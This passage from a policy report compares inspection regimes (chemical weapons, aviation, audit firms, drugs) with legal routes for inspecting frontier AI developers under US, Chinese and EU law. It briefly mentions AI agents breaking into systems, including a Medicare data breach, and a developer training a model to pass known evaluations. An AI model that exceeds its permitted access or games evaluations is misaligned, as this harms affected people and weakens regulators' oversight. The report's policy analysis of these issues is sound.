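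Closely regulated industries are an exception, because their long history of government oversight means that owners can expect little privacy from it. The Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court struck down the requirement, five to four, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The majority said the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

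A government lawyer could reasonably argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, but the industry's short history of regulation weakens that argument. The first American state laws aimed specifically at frontier developers date from 2025, while governments have regulated liquor for centuries. Anyone drafting an AI inspection law should probably assume that inspectors will need a warrant, or at least that a company will be able to go to a judge before it has to comply.

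This would not be much of an obstacle for routine visits. There are so few frontier developers that a law could have inspectors visit every one each year, and a plan that covers every developer is at least as neutral as random selection. Visits after an incident would be harder, especially if Congress required a criminal warrant, as it did for chemical challenge inspections. The Constitution may not require one when inspectors are checking safety rules rather than looking for a crime, because *Barlow's* also allows an administrative warrant where there is specific evidence of a violation.

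### The national-security exits

The United States kept several exceptions to the inspections it had agreed to. The broadest is section 307 of the 1998 act, which lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. He does not have to show that the threat is serious or even likely. The convention has no matching clause, so a president who used this power to stop a challenge inspection would comply with American law but put the United States in breach of the treaty.

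The 1998 act also prohibits samples that inspectors take in the United States from being sent to laboratories abroad, although the convention allows the OPCW to use laboratories it has approved in various countries. Inspectors can still have the samples analyzed at American laboratories that the OPCW has approved, but the results are less convincing to a suspicious government because the analysis is done on the accused state's territory. If every state had the same rule, samples would always be analyzed in the accused state.

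The President can also object to individual inspectors, and no court may review his decision. He must give great weight to any reasonable belief that an inspector's participation would pose a risk to national security or the country's economic well-being. Escorts must also prevent inspectors from obtaining any technology covered by American arms export controls, unless the government authorises its release.

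The national security exclusion in the American Additional Protocol covers even more. Article 1 excludes any application of the protocol that would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them. For weapons laboratories, this leaves a fairly clear line between what the IAEA can and can't see. That line would be much harder to draw in an AI company that provides versions of the same model to civilian and military customers, and an exemption worded this way could cover the company's most important system.

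These clauses leave routine inspection of declared chemical plants largely intact, and that is most of what the OPCW does, so they don't prove that the United States never meant to be inspected. They matter most in the rare case when an accusation is serious and the host government has something to hide. The United States has kept the final decision for itself in that case.

### What happens if an inspector leaks a secret

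The convention's confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to request only the minimum information it needs, and lets states designate what they hand over as confidential. The organisation classifies confidential material as restricted, protected or highly protected, and limits access to staff who need it for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends. The Director-General can discipline anyone who breaks one and, in a serious case, waive the person's immunity from prosecution. A special commission deals with disputes between a member state and the organisation.

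However, under the annex the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret could not expect compensation from the organization.

Congress therefore made the US government liable. According to the Federation of American Scientists text of section 103 of the 1998 act, a company can sue the United States if an OPCW inspector takes or reveals its proprietary information without authorisation. The government may not plead sovereign immunity. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. This shift in the burden of proof matters because a company can rarely show exactly how a competitor learned something. The company must give notice of its claim a year before filing, and during that year the State Department tries to get redress through diplomacy.

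The act also lets the United States sue an inspector's home country for reimbursement if that country directed the inspector's conduct and refuses to pay. Foreign inspectors whose conduct has cost the government money face sanctions for at least ten years, as do foreign companies that knowingly helped extract the secret. A country that knowingly helped faces sanctions for at least five years, unless it pays or the President waives them on national security grounds. A leaker whose disclosure caused an American company losses cannot get a U.S. visa, nor can the leaker's spouse or minor children. American officials who disclose protected business information can go to prison for up to five years, and the act's secrecy rules also cover OPCW staff.

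This protection is generous for an ordinary trade secret, but it would do less for an AI developer that lost its model weights. A court can put a price on a stolen chemical process, and a patent or a lead in the market may preserve some of the process's value. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, and if the thief used the model for cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on people with no claim under such a law. An AI statute would therefore need rules that keep inspectors from taking the weights away. Compensation would still be useful for smaller losses and might make companies more willing to consent.

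### What already exists for AI

None of these mechanisms currently apply to AI developers. The OPCW has 193 member states and long experience of inspecting private firms. But as Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, it cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its tests of a model's chemical weapons knowledge for outside review. The closest thing in American law is an audit requirement in Illinois.

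Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first of the three to require annual independent audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, mainly require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not begin until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

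The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, applies its audit requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

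In return, the developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove anything, restrict note-taking, and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These rules resemble the IAEA's practice of reading sensitive design documents at the plant. They also show that a state legislature has been willing to require AI companies to give auditors access to confidential material when the conditions protect the companies' secrets.

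The section on audits sets no nationality requirement, so a developer could hire a foreign firm with the necessary expertise, or presumably an international institute. But it has no duty to hire either, and it could use its power to protect "the national security of the United States" to restrict what foreign auditors see. The auditor works under a contract with the developer, and no foreign government or international body gains any right to send one.

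The developer also largely sets its own standard. The act lists the subjects a safety framework must cover, but the developer chooses its thresholds and how it will respond when a model crosses them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a company cannot decide which chemicals belong on the schedules.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who the auditors should be. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill required a developer to admit any auditor, domestic or international.

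The table compares the main parts of the chemical weapons law with the Illinois act, which comes closest to it.

| Chemical weapons law | Nearest equivalent in Illinois | Still missing for a treaty on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A national authority that receives the OPCW's notices | A state agency and the attorney general, who receive incident reports | A federal office with an international counterpart |
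| Lists of chemicals and quantities that bring a plant under the rules | Thresholds for computing power and revenue | Definitions that several countries share |
| Production records that inspectors can read | Audit reports, which the developer keeps while a model is in use and for five years after | A duty to keep training, monitoring and agent logs |
| Entry by consent or with a warrant | Access for an auditor whom the developer hires | A right of entry for official inspectors |
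| Government escorts who settle disputes over access | Security rules that the developer imposes | An official who can settle disputes on the spot |
| Secrecy duties, compensation and sanctions for leaks | Redactions, confidentiality rules and exemptions from public-records requests | Compensation for leaks by foreign inspectors |

Illinois cannot supply the missing parts itself, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. A law admitting inspectors under an international agreement would have to come from Congress. Congress would also have to decide how far to copy section 102 of the chemical weapons act, which bars the government from making anyone give up a constitutional right in exchange for a federal contract or benefit. Without a similar clause, the government could try to require AI companies to consent to inspections before selling models to federal agencies. It might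 then need fewer warrants, but the companies would probably challenge the requirement in court.

### Chinese law

China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention too, and OPCW inspectors visit its chemical plants, so its legal system can allow foreign inspections that the government has agreed to. Without a specific agreement on AI, a Chinese developer that opened its systems to foreigners would face restrictions under several general laws.

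Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. It is unclear whether an international AI inspectorate would count as such a body, and few companies would want to risk breaking the law to find out. The same article requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so an inspection treaty could provide a lawful route. Data that the government classes as "important" must also pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before it leaves the country. The effect could be much like that of the American rule on samples, with inspectors allowed to read a log in Hangzhou but not to take it out of China.

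China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, is harder to plan for. It covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence, and officials have wide discretion over what to classify. A developer might not know in advance whether the law covered a training method or a military customer's records, and its staff could face prosecution if they guessed wrong. The government would need to decide before an inspection what inspectors could see. An American company can insist that a judge approve the search, but in China the decision would rest mainly with the government, and a company would have much less chance of stopping a visit the government had approved.

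## Audits that come with membership of an international organisation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal, has audited 187 of its 193 member states. Its auditors examine the government authority that licenses pilots, certifies airlines and inspects airports, and judge whether that authority is doing its job. They do not audit airlines, and because the national authority does the inspecting, they have little need for warrants or companies' trade secrets. In 2024 ICAO audited both China and the United States, neither of which is obliged to accept nuclear safeguards.

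States accept these audits because they want the benefits of membership. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, members must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the issuing state applies at least ICAO's minimum standards. A state that stops supervising its airlines properly can no longer count on this recognition, and its airlines may lose foreign routes.

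### How ICAO audits a government

At ICAO's 1992 Assembly, members worried that some states seemed unable to supervise aviation safety. In 1998 the Assembly adopted Resolution A32-11, which directed ICAO to carry out regular, mandatory audits of every member, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. The journalist Graham Warwick reported at the time that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers, though ICAO cannot fine a state or ground an aircraft.

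An Assembly resolution is not a treaty, so ICAO also signs a memorandum of understanding with each state. By signing, a state accepts that ICAO will publish the audit results and flag any serious safety concern that the state does not quickly address. The state must also answer ICAO's mandatory information requests. If it does not answer fully and on time, ICAO can still record a finding against it.

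The auditors work through a standard set of questions about eight "critical elements" of a safety system. Five concern what a state has to set up: aviation law, detailed regulations, a supervisory authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance for them. The other three concern whether the state issues licences and certificates, keeps checking the holders, and resolves the safety problems it finds. According to ICAO, a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. Every question counts equally, and each answer is marked either satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

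A "significant safety concern" is a separate and more urgent finding. ICAO records one when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by letting an airline, airport or other licence holder keep operating without meeting minimum requirements. Every member state receives the full technical details and can decide whether to restrict flights. Security audits, which cover matters such as passenger screening, are confidential because publishing the gaps could help an attacker.

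The average safety score was 67.71 percent at the end of 2024, and 133 of the 187 audited states scored at least 60 (ICAO, 2025). Nine significant safety concerns remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO reported in July 2026 that the average had reached 69 percent in 2025. These scores measure how well governments supervise aviation, so a score of 60 does not necessarily mean that a state's airlines are dangerous.

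Nigeria's recent audits show how a country corrects the problems that an audit finds. ICAO audited the country in 2023 and gave it about 70 percent overall. Its worst area was aerodromes, where 53 unsatisfactory answers left it with 57.5 percent, according to African Pilot (2026). The government analysed the causes and agreed a corrective action plan with ICAO. An ICAO team returned to Abuja from 15 to 22 April 2026 to check the corrections, as Logistafrica's *Nigeria* describes, and raised the overall score to 91.45 percent. The preliminary score for aerodromes was 95.16 percent. Nigeria's airports authority, which has an interest in good results, publicised these scores, but ICAO carried out the assessment.

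### Where the pressure comes from

Most of the penalty for a bad result comes from other states. In 1992, before ICAO's programme existed, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. Like ICAO, the FAA examines the foreign government's supervision against ICAO's standards, and it places the country in one of two categories. Airlines from a country in the lower category, Category 2, can usually keep their existing US flights but cannot add any, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. These restrictions apply even to well-run airlines, which gives them a strong reason to press their government for better inspectors.

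Thailand felt this pressure in 2015. After an ICAO audit that January found serious faults in how the country certified its airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. ICAO publicly flagged the concern in June, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. The Thai government replaced its aviation regulator and required its airlines to be certified again. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the FAA, which makes its own judgement, kept its restrictions until it returned Thailand to Category 1 in 2025.

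These audits put little pressure on a government that has little left to lose by failing them. ICAO raised a safety concern about Russia in 2022, after Russia had re-registered leased foreign aircraft. Sanctions had already closed most Western routes to Russian airlines, so the government had little to gain by satisfying the auditors. The concern was still open at the end of 2024.

States can also delay audits. They postponed seven ICAO safety activities in 2025, a year in which ICAO carried out 20, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). For the confidential security audits, states asked to postpone about 30 percent between 2022 and 2024. ICAO has responded with an escalation procedure, under which a state that keeps postponing its audit may receive a mandatory information request and eventually a significant safety concern. The state may also have to pay costs that ICAO can't recover.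 These sanctions are milder than the response to an open refusal of treaty inspectors, but they make stalling less beneficial.

### Shipping and money laundering

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began offering voluntary audits to governments in 2006. The audits examined how each state supervised ships under its flag and carried out its duties in its ports and coastal waters. They became compulsory on 1 January 2016, on a seven-year cycle.

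The IMO made this change by amending treaties that its members had already joined, including the Safety of Life at Sea Convention. Under that convention, an amendment of this kind takes effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. Governments that did nothing therefore became legally bound to accept audits. This is much faster than negotiating a new treaty and waiting for each parliament to ratify it, but it requires a widely ratified treaty to amend, and there is no such treaty on AI.

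Unlike ICAO, the IMO does not publish country scores, and it leaves states' names out of the general lessons it circulates. Much of the pressure on states comes from ports. In the inspection system that European countries and Canada share, a ship can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag state has been through an IMO audit. Even when audits were voluntary, this gave governments that register many ships a commercial reason to invite auditors.

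The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its remit later grew to include terrorist financing. Its members have no treaty obligation to follow its 40 recommendations, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional bodies linked to the FATF. Experts from other governments visit each country, interview officials and banks, and assess both its laws and how well they work.

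A country with poor results normally gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The FATF puts the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, on a "black list" and asks governments to take countermeasures. Before a country leaves the grey list, assessors visit to check that the reforms are in place. By then the government usually wants the visit, because it can't get off the list without one. Nigeria was on the grey list from February 2023 to October 2025, while it was also working to improve its aviation score.

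The FATF's recommendations have no legal force, and banks do much of the enforcement. They treat listed countries as riskier, ask customers there more questions, and sometimes stop serving them. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when the FATF adds a country to its grey list.

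### Do the audits change behaviour?

The best evidence that listing changes laws is a 2019 article by the political scientist Julia Morse, which found that countries on the FATF's lists were more likely than others to make terrorist financing a crime on the FATF's terms. Stricter laws do not necessarily reduce crime, though. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent a decade earlier. On one of the hardest subjects, identifying a company's real owners, about half had the necessary laws, but only 9 percent were getting good results from them.

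Aviation has a similar gap between rules and practice, though it looks smaller. At the end of 2024, the weakest of ICAO's eight elements was the resolution of safety problems, which scored 57.14 percent, followed by continuing surveillance at 63.07 percent. Both concern what a regulator does after it has written its rules. In 2026, ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to assess how states supervise companies' safety management. Part of the training covered how to tell a process that exists only on paper from one that people use.

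Average scores across the audit areas rose by 7.7 points between 2014 and 2024, so states have improved by ICAO's measure. But a state's score sometimes falls when ICAO audits it again. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of about 11 points and 17 fell by an average of about 17, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. This is probably because follow-up visits, like the one to Nigeria, check faults that ICAO has already found and so tend to raise scores, whereas a full audit can find new faults. Nigeria's score of 91 percent will be stronger evidence of improvement if its next full audit produces a similar result.

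It is harder to say whether the audits have saved lives. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents since 1999 with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years, and the actual number has fallen while traffic has grown. The comparison can't separate the effect of the audits from that of better aircraft, training and navigation, and ICAO credits several initiatives. Annual figures are even less useful. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people.

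The audits are also harder for poor and small states. A country with a handful of aircraft still has to pass laws, write manuals and employ specialists, who can earn more at an airline. ICAO has asked a new study group to look for more practical ways to help small states. Several Eastern Caribbean countries already share the work through a single aviation regulator.

Rich countries are better able to escape the consequences of a bad report. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but has never put the country on the grey list. The United States did much better in other areas, so this alone doesn't prove favouritism. Still, few banks would shun the United States even if the FATF told them to. In 2024 the FATF changed its procedure so that the poorest countries are less likely to be listed and have longer to improve first.

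### Certifying the regulators of AI

Two papers from 2023 proposed adapting these audits to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a possible governance organisation that would set standards, help countries meet them, and perhaps monitor their compliance. It cites ICAO, the IMO and the FATF as bodies that already monitor national regulation. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, develops a version called jurisdictional certification.

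Under the proposal, states would create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. The organisation would examine a state's laws, regulator and enforcement, and certify the state if they met the standards. It would not certify companies or individual AI projects. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to them, and the organisation could make both measures a condition of certification. A state that wanted to keep its access to chips and customers would then have to regulate its own developers and restrict trade with uncertified states.

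Certification would not have given Australia the right to read OpenAI's logs after the Medicare breach. The certifiers would have checked whether an American regulator could obtain the logs, had staff who could understand them, and made sure that the company fixed the problem. Australia would have had to trust that regulator, as it trusts the FAA to supervise American airlines. This is clearly worse than an inspection of its own for a government that wants to know what happened on 19 June, but an AI company or a host state worried about espionage would accept it much more readily, because foreigners would examine the regulator's work and would not need to enter the company's systems.

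The proposal depends on there being a regulator to certify. When ICAO began its audits in 1999, many governments had been supervising airlines for decades. *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that many countries had no systems for managing the deployment of advanced AI models. In the United States, the federal government has no equivalent of the FAA for AI, and even Illinois leaves its audits to private firms. An international auditor could report the lack of a federal regulator today, but that is already known.

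A second difficulty is the small number of host states. ICAO's members can restrict Thai airlines without much harm to themselves, because there are plenty of other airlines. If an AI organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would have to give up American models and many products made with their help, so they might issue the certificate anyway. On the other hand, an organisation with so few important host states could visit each of them every year. ICAO conducted 36 full audits in the three years to the end of 2024. At that pace, auditing all its members would take about 16 years, which would be far too slow for AI.

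### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a looser arrangement, a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018 and Bailey chairs now. He called for it in a Bloomberg interview in mid-September 2026, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

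The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are mostly finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from the larger economies. Its charter says it creates no legal rights or obligations, and the board has no power to enter a bank. Members agree to follow international standards and undergo peer review. A country review examines how one member has dealt with weaknesses that the IMF and the World Bank identified earlier. A thematic review compares all the members on one subject, such as how they would wind up a failing bank.

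In either kind of review, national authorities answer a questionnaire, and a team of officials from other members drafts a report with the FSB's staff. The members, including the country under review, discuss the draft and then publish the report. A government that ignores the recommendations faces criticism from its peers and perhaps from investors, but no legal penalty.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can work because its members are officials with legal powers at home. It publishes an annual list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly name the developers that need the closest supervision, but most of its members' governments would lack the staff or the legal powers to supervise them.

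Canada's description of the new board also goes well beyond the FSB's role. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in September that the board would evaluate AI models before release to check that they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The FSB does not examine individual banks before they sell a product. A board that tested models would need the developers or the host state to give it access, and a charter without legal force could not compel either to do so. A board that only reviewed how national authorities test models would be closer to the FSB and far easier to set up, but it would have to rely on what those authorities told it.

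The politics were difficult from the start. Solomon discussed the board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, the same day that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Carney also signed a statement by 20 states that day asking UN members to explore a new international institution. In November, Canada, five other governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in which the companies agreed to some independent testing. The American and Chinese governments did not sign it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

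By 3 December Solomon was describing the board as more urgent. "We need to set something up very quickly," he said at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa, according to Global News (2026). Days earlier, an apparent attack on federal government systems, which the government linked to AI, had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. When reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, he did not answer directly and said that Canada was working with its allies.

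## Access as a condition of selling in a market

A government with a large enough market can get foreign companies to open their files without a treaty by making access a condition of selling there. It imposes the penalty for refusing within its own territory, so the limits on enforcement abroad do not apply. The state where the company is based can still block access by forbidding the company to cooperate. China blocked American inspections of audit firms this way for years, until the United States threatened to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges.

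### Audit firms in China

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's recent audits, question the staff, and read the work papers, which record what the auditors tested and found. A firm that audits a company with shares traded in the United States must register with the board and accept inspection, wherever the firm is based.

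Chinese firms registered, but their government would not let the board inspect them, arguing that work papers could contain state secrets and that foreign regulators had no right to gather evidence on Chinese soil. A 2009 rule kept the papers in China. The securities law in force since March 2020 also forbids anyone to send documents about securities business out of the country without official approval.

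The United States first put pressure on the auditors. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding work papers. American law required the firms to hand over the papers, but Chinese law prohibited it. A judge ordered a six-month ban for four of the firms in 2014, but the SEC settled a year later for $500,000 each.

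The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 shifted the consequences of blocked inspections to the listed companies. Congress passed it months after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented about $300 million in sales. Under the act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms there, and the SEC identifies the listed companies that used those firms. If a company was identified three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in its shares on exchanges and over the counter.

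The board made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, which started the countdown to a US trading ban for more than 200 companies. The following April, China proposed dropping its requirement that Chinese regulators lead any on-site inspection. On 26 August 2022, the board signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry that let the board alone choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its staff could read complete work papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone who had worked on an audit. They could view but not keep some data, such as personal information. Chinese officials would pass on the papers and take part in the interviews, a role similar to that of government escorts during chemical plant inspections.

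More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent about two months in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers Hong Kong. On 15 December 2022 the board announced that it had received complete access for the first time and withdrew its 2021 findings. It later reported serious faults in seven of the eight audits examined, so the inspectors had evidently seen more than files prepared to impress them.

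China had refused for well over a decade, but it gave way 20 months after the act became law. The market at stake was large. A US congressional commission counted 252 Chinese companies on the main American exchanges in January 2023, with a combined value of about $1 trillion.

But on 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York. Their work papers were probably among those that Beijing least wanted foreigners to read, so the United States lost its claim on some of the most sensitive companies, although it gained access to those that stayed.

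The board can make a new finding that it is unable to inspect whenever the Chinese authorities obstruct it. In December 2022, Congress shortened the period of blocked inspections that leads to delisting from three years to two. The board kept inspecting in mainland China and Hong Kong, and had made no new finding by the end of 2024. The threat of delisting remains in American law, and China's consent probably depends on it.

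### Drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a simpler rule for foreign medicines. Since 2012, American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The agency does not have to prove that the factory is hiding anything. The drug becomes illegal to sell in the United States, even if nothing is wrong with it, and the FDA can stop shipments at the border.

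FDA inspectors still need visas from the host government. The agency used to announce most foreign visits well in advance, but in 2025 it said it would make more of them without warning. It can also forgo a visit when it trusts another regulator's inspections. Under an agreement with the EU, for example, each side can rely on the other's factory inspections.

Banning a product is harder when patients depend on it. The FDA has let in some medicines from factories whose other products it had banned, to avoid shortages. A government whose hospitals and companies relied on one AI model would face a similar choice if the model's developer refused inspection.

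### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to companies ("providers") that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

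Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' voluntary cooperation, as it did in its talks with Anthropic about the Mythos model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had promised that from then on developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where needed, for access to models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

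The usual first step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. But the company searches its own files and decides which ones answer the request, so the Commission can't easily tell if the company has left out a log that the Commission doesn't know exists.

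The European Commission's *Article 92* goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can do this if the provider's answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks at EU level, especially after a formal alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. The second of these grounds doesn't require any suspicion that the company broke the law. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, but Article 92 gives the board no veto. The chemical weapons council, by contrast, can stop a challenge inspection by a three-quarters vote.

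The Commission may ask for access through an application programming interface (API), the channel that software uses to query a model, or through other technical means, "including source code". That wording left a lot open. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, spells out what the Commission can ask for:

- Access through an API, which allows evaluators to run large numbers of tests. The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes, so a provider can't comply on paper with a connection too slow to use.
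- Internal access and source code. These could show how the company's own version differs from the public one.
- Model weights, which open the way to white-box testing.
- The infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators could check security settings and monitoring where the model actually runs.
- The ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation.

Access may include everything the provider's employees can reach, and the regulation does not limit it to that. The provider must also ensure that technical or other constraints don't materially impede the evaluation. On paper, this is much deeper than the black-box access that outside assessors often get.

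The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging of what evaluators do. A company that could read the evaluators' questions might work out what they suspected, or train the model to pass the same tests next time. But security teams use access logs to detect someone copying the weights. The regulation allows logging to be disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, and the Commission would need to agree on some other safeguard against theft.

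This power covers records of the Commission's own access, and does not by itself give evaluators the old agent logs that would show what a model did on a particular day. For an event like the Medicare breach, the Commission would probably request those logs under Article 91 and use Article 92 to test whether the model tends to repeat the behaviour.

Each decision sets its own deadline for granting access, since the regulation has no general one, and a provider with good reasons can ask for more time. The Commission can also arrange to receive information in real time, and it decides how and for how long. A long-running feed from a developer's monitoring system would be more like the resident inspection at Votkinsk than a single visit, although the regulation gives no example of how the Commission would use such a feed.

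### Who the evaluators are

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by a procurement procedure, or directly from the Scientific Panel. The experts must keep the provider's information confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment.

To judge an evaluator's independence, the European Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts are not an automatic bar under the regulation. The test may be hard to apply, because the groups with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it under contract with the developers. A strict reading would exclude many of the best-qualified people, while a loose one would let a company's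 recent contractors evaluate it.

A provider can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. This puts the Commission in a much stronger position than inspectorates have under the nuclear rule, which lets a state reject an inspector without giving reasons.

### What happens after a refusal

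If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A company facing withdrawal of its model could commit to regular outside checks that continue after the investigation ends.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that withhold information, deny access for an evaluation or ignore a measure under Article 93. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €600 million. American law would fine a chemical company about $17.6 million for refusing inspectors for a year, though it also allows prison sentences, which Article 101 does not.

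Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can ask to see the file, and can later challenge the decision in the Court of Justice of the European Union. The process could take years, but the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and it has made an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

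The American delisting law left the SEC little choice once the required number of years had passed. In the EU, the Commission decides whether to move from questions to an evaluation, and from an evaluation to a fine, and the company or the US government could put pressure on it at each step. The Commission can also act within days, whereas the SEC had to wait for those years to pass.

### The first requests

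At the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed the Commission on their agents' break-ins before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it first used them that month to request information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

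One of the two sets went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq, which gives the date as 29 August. The second set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, and the monitoring of models already on sale. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set.

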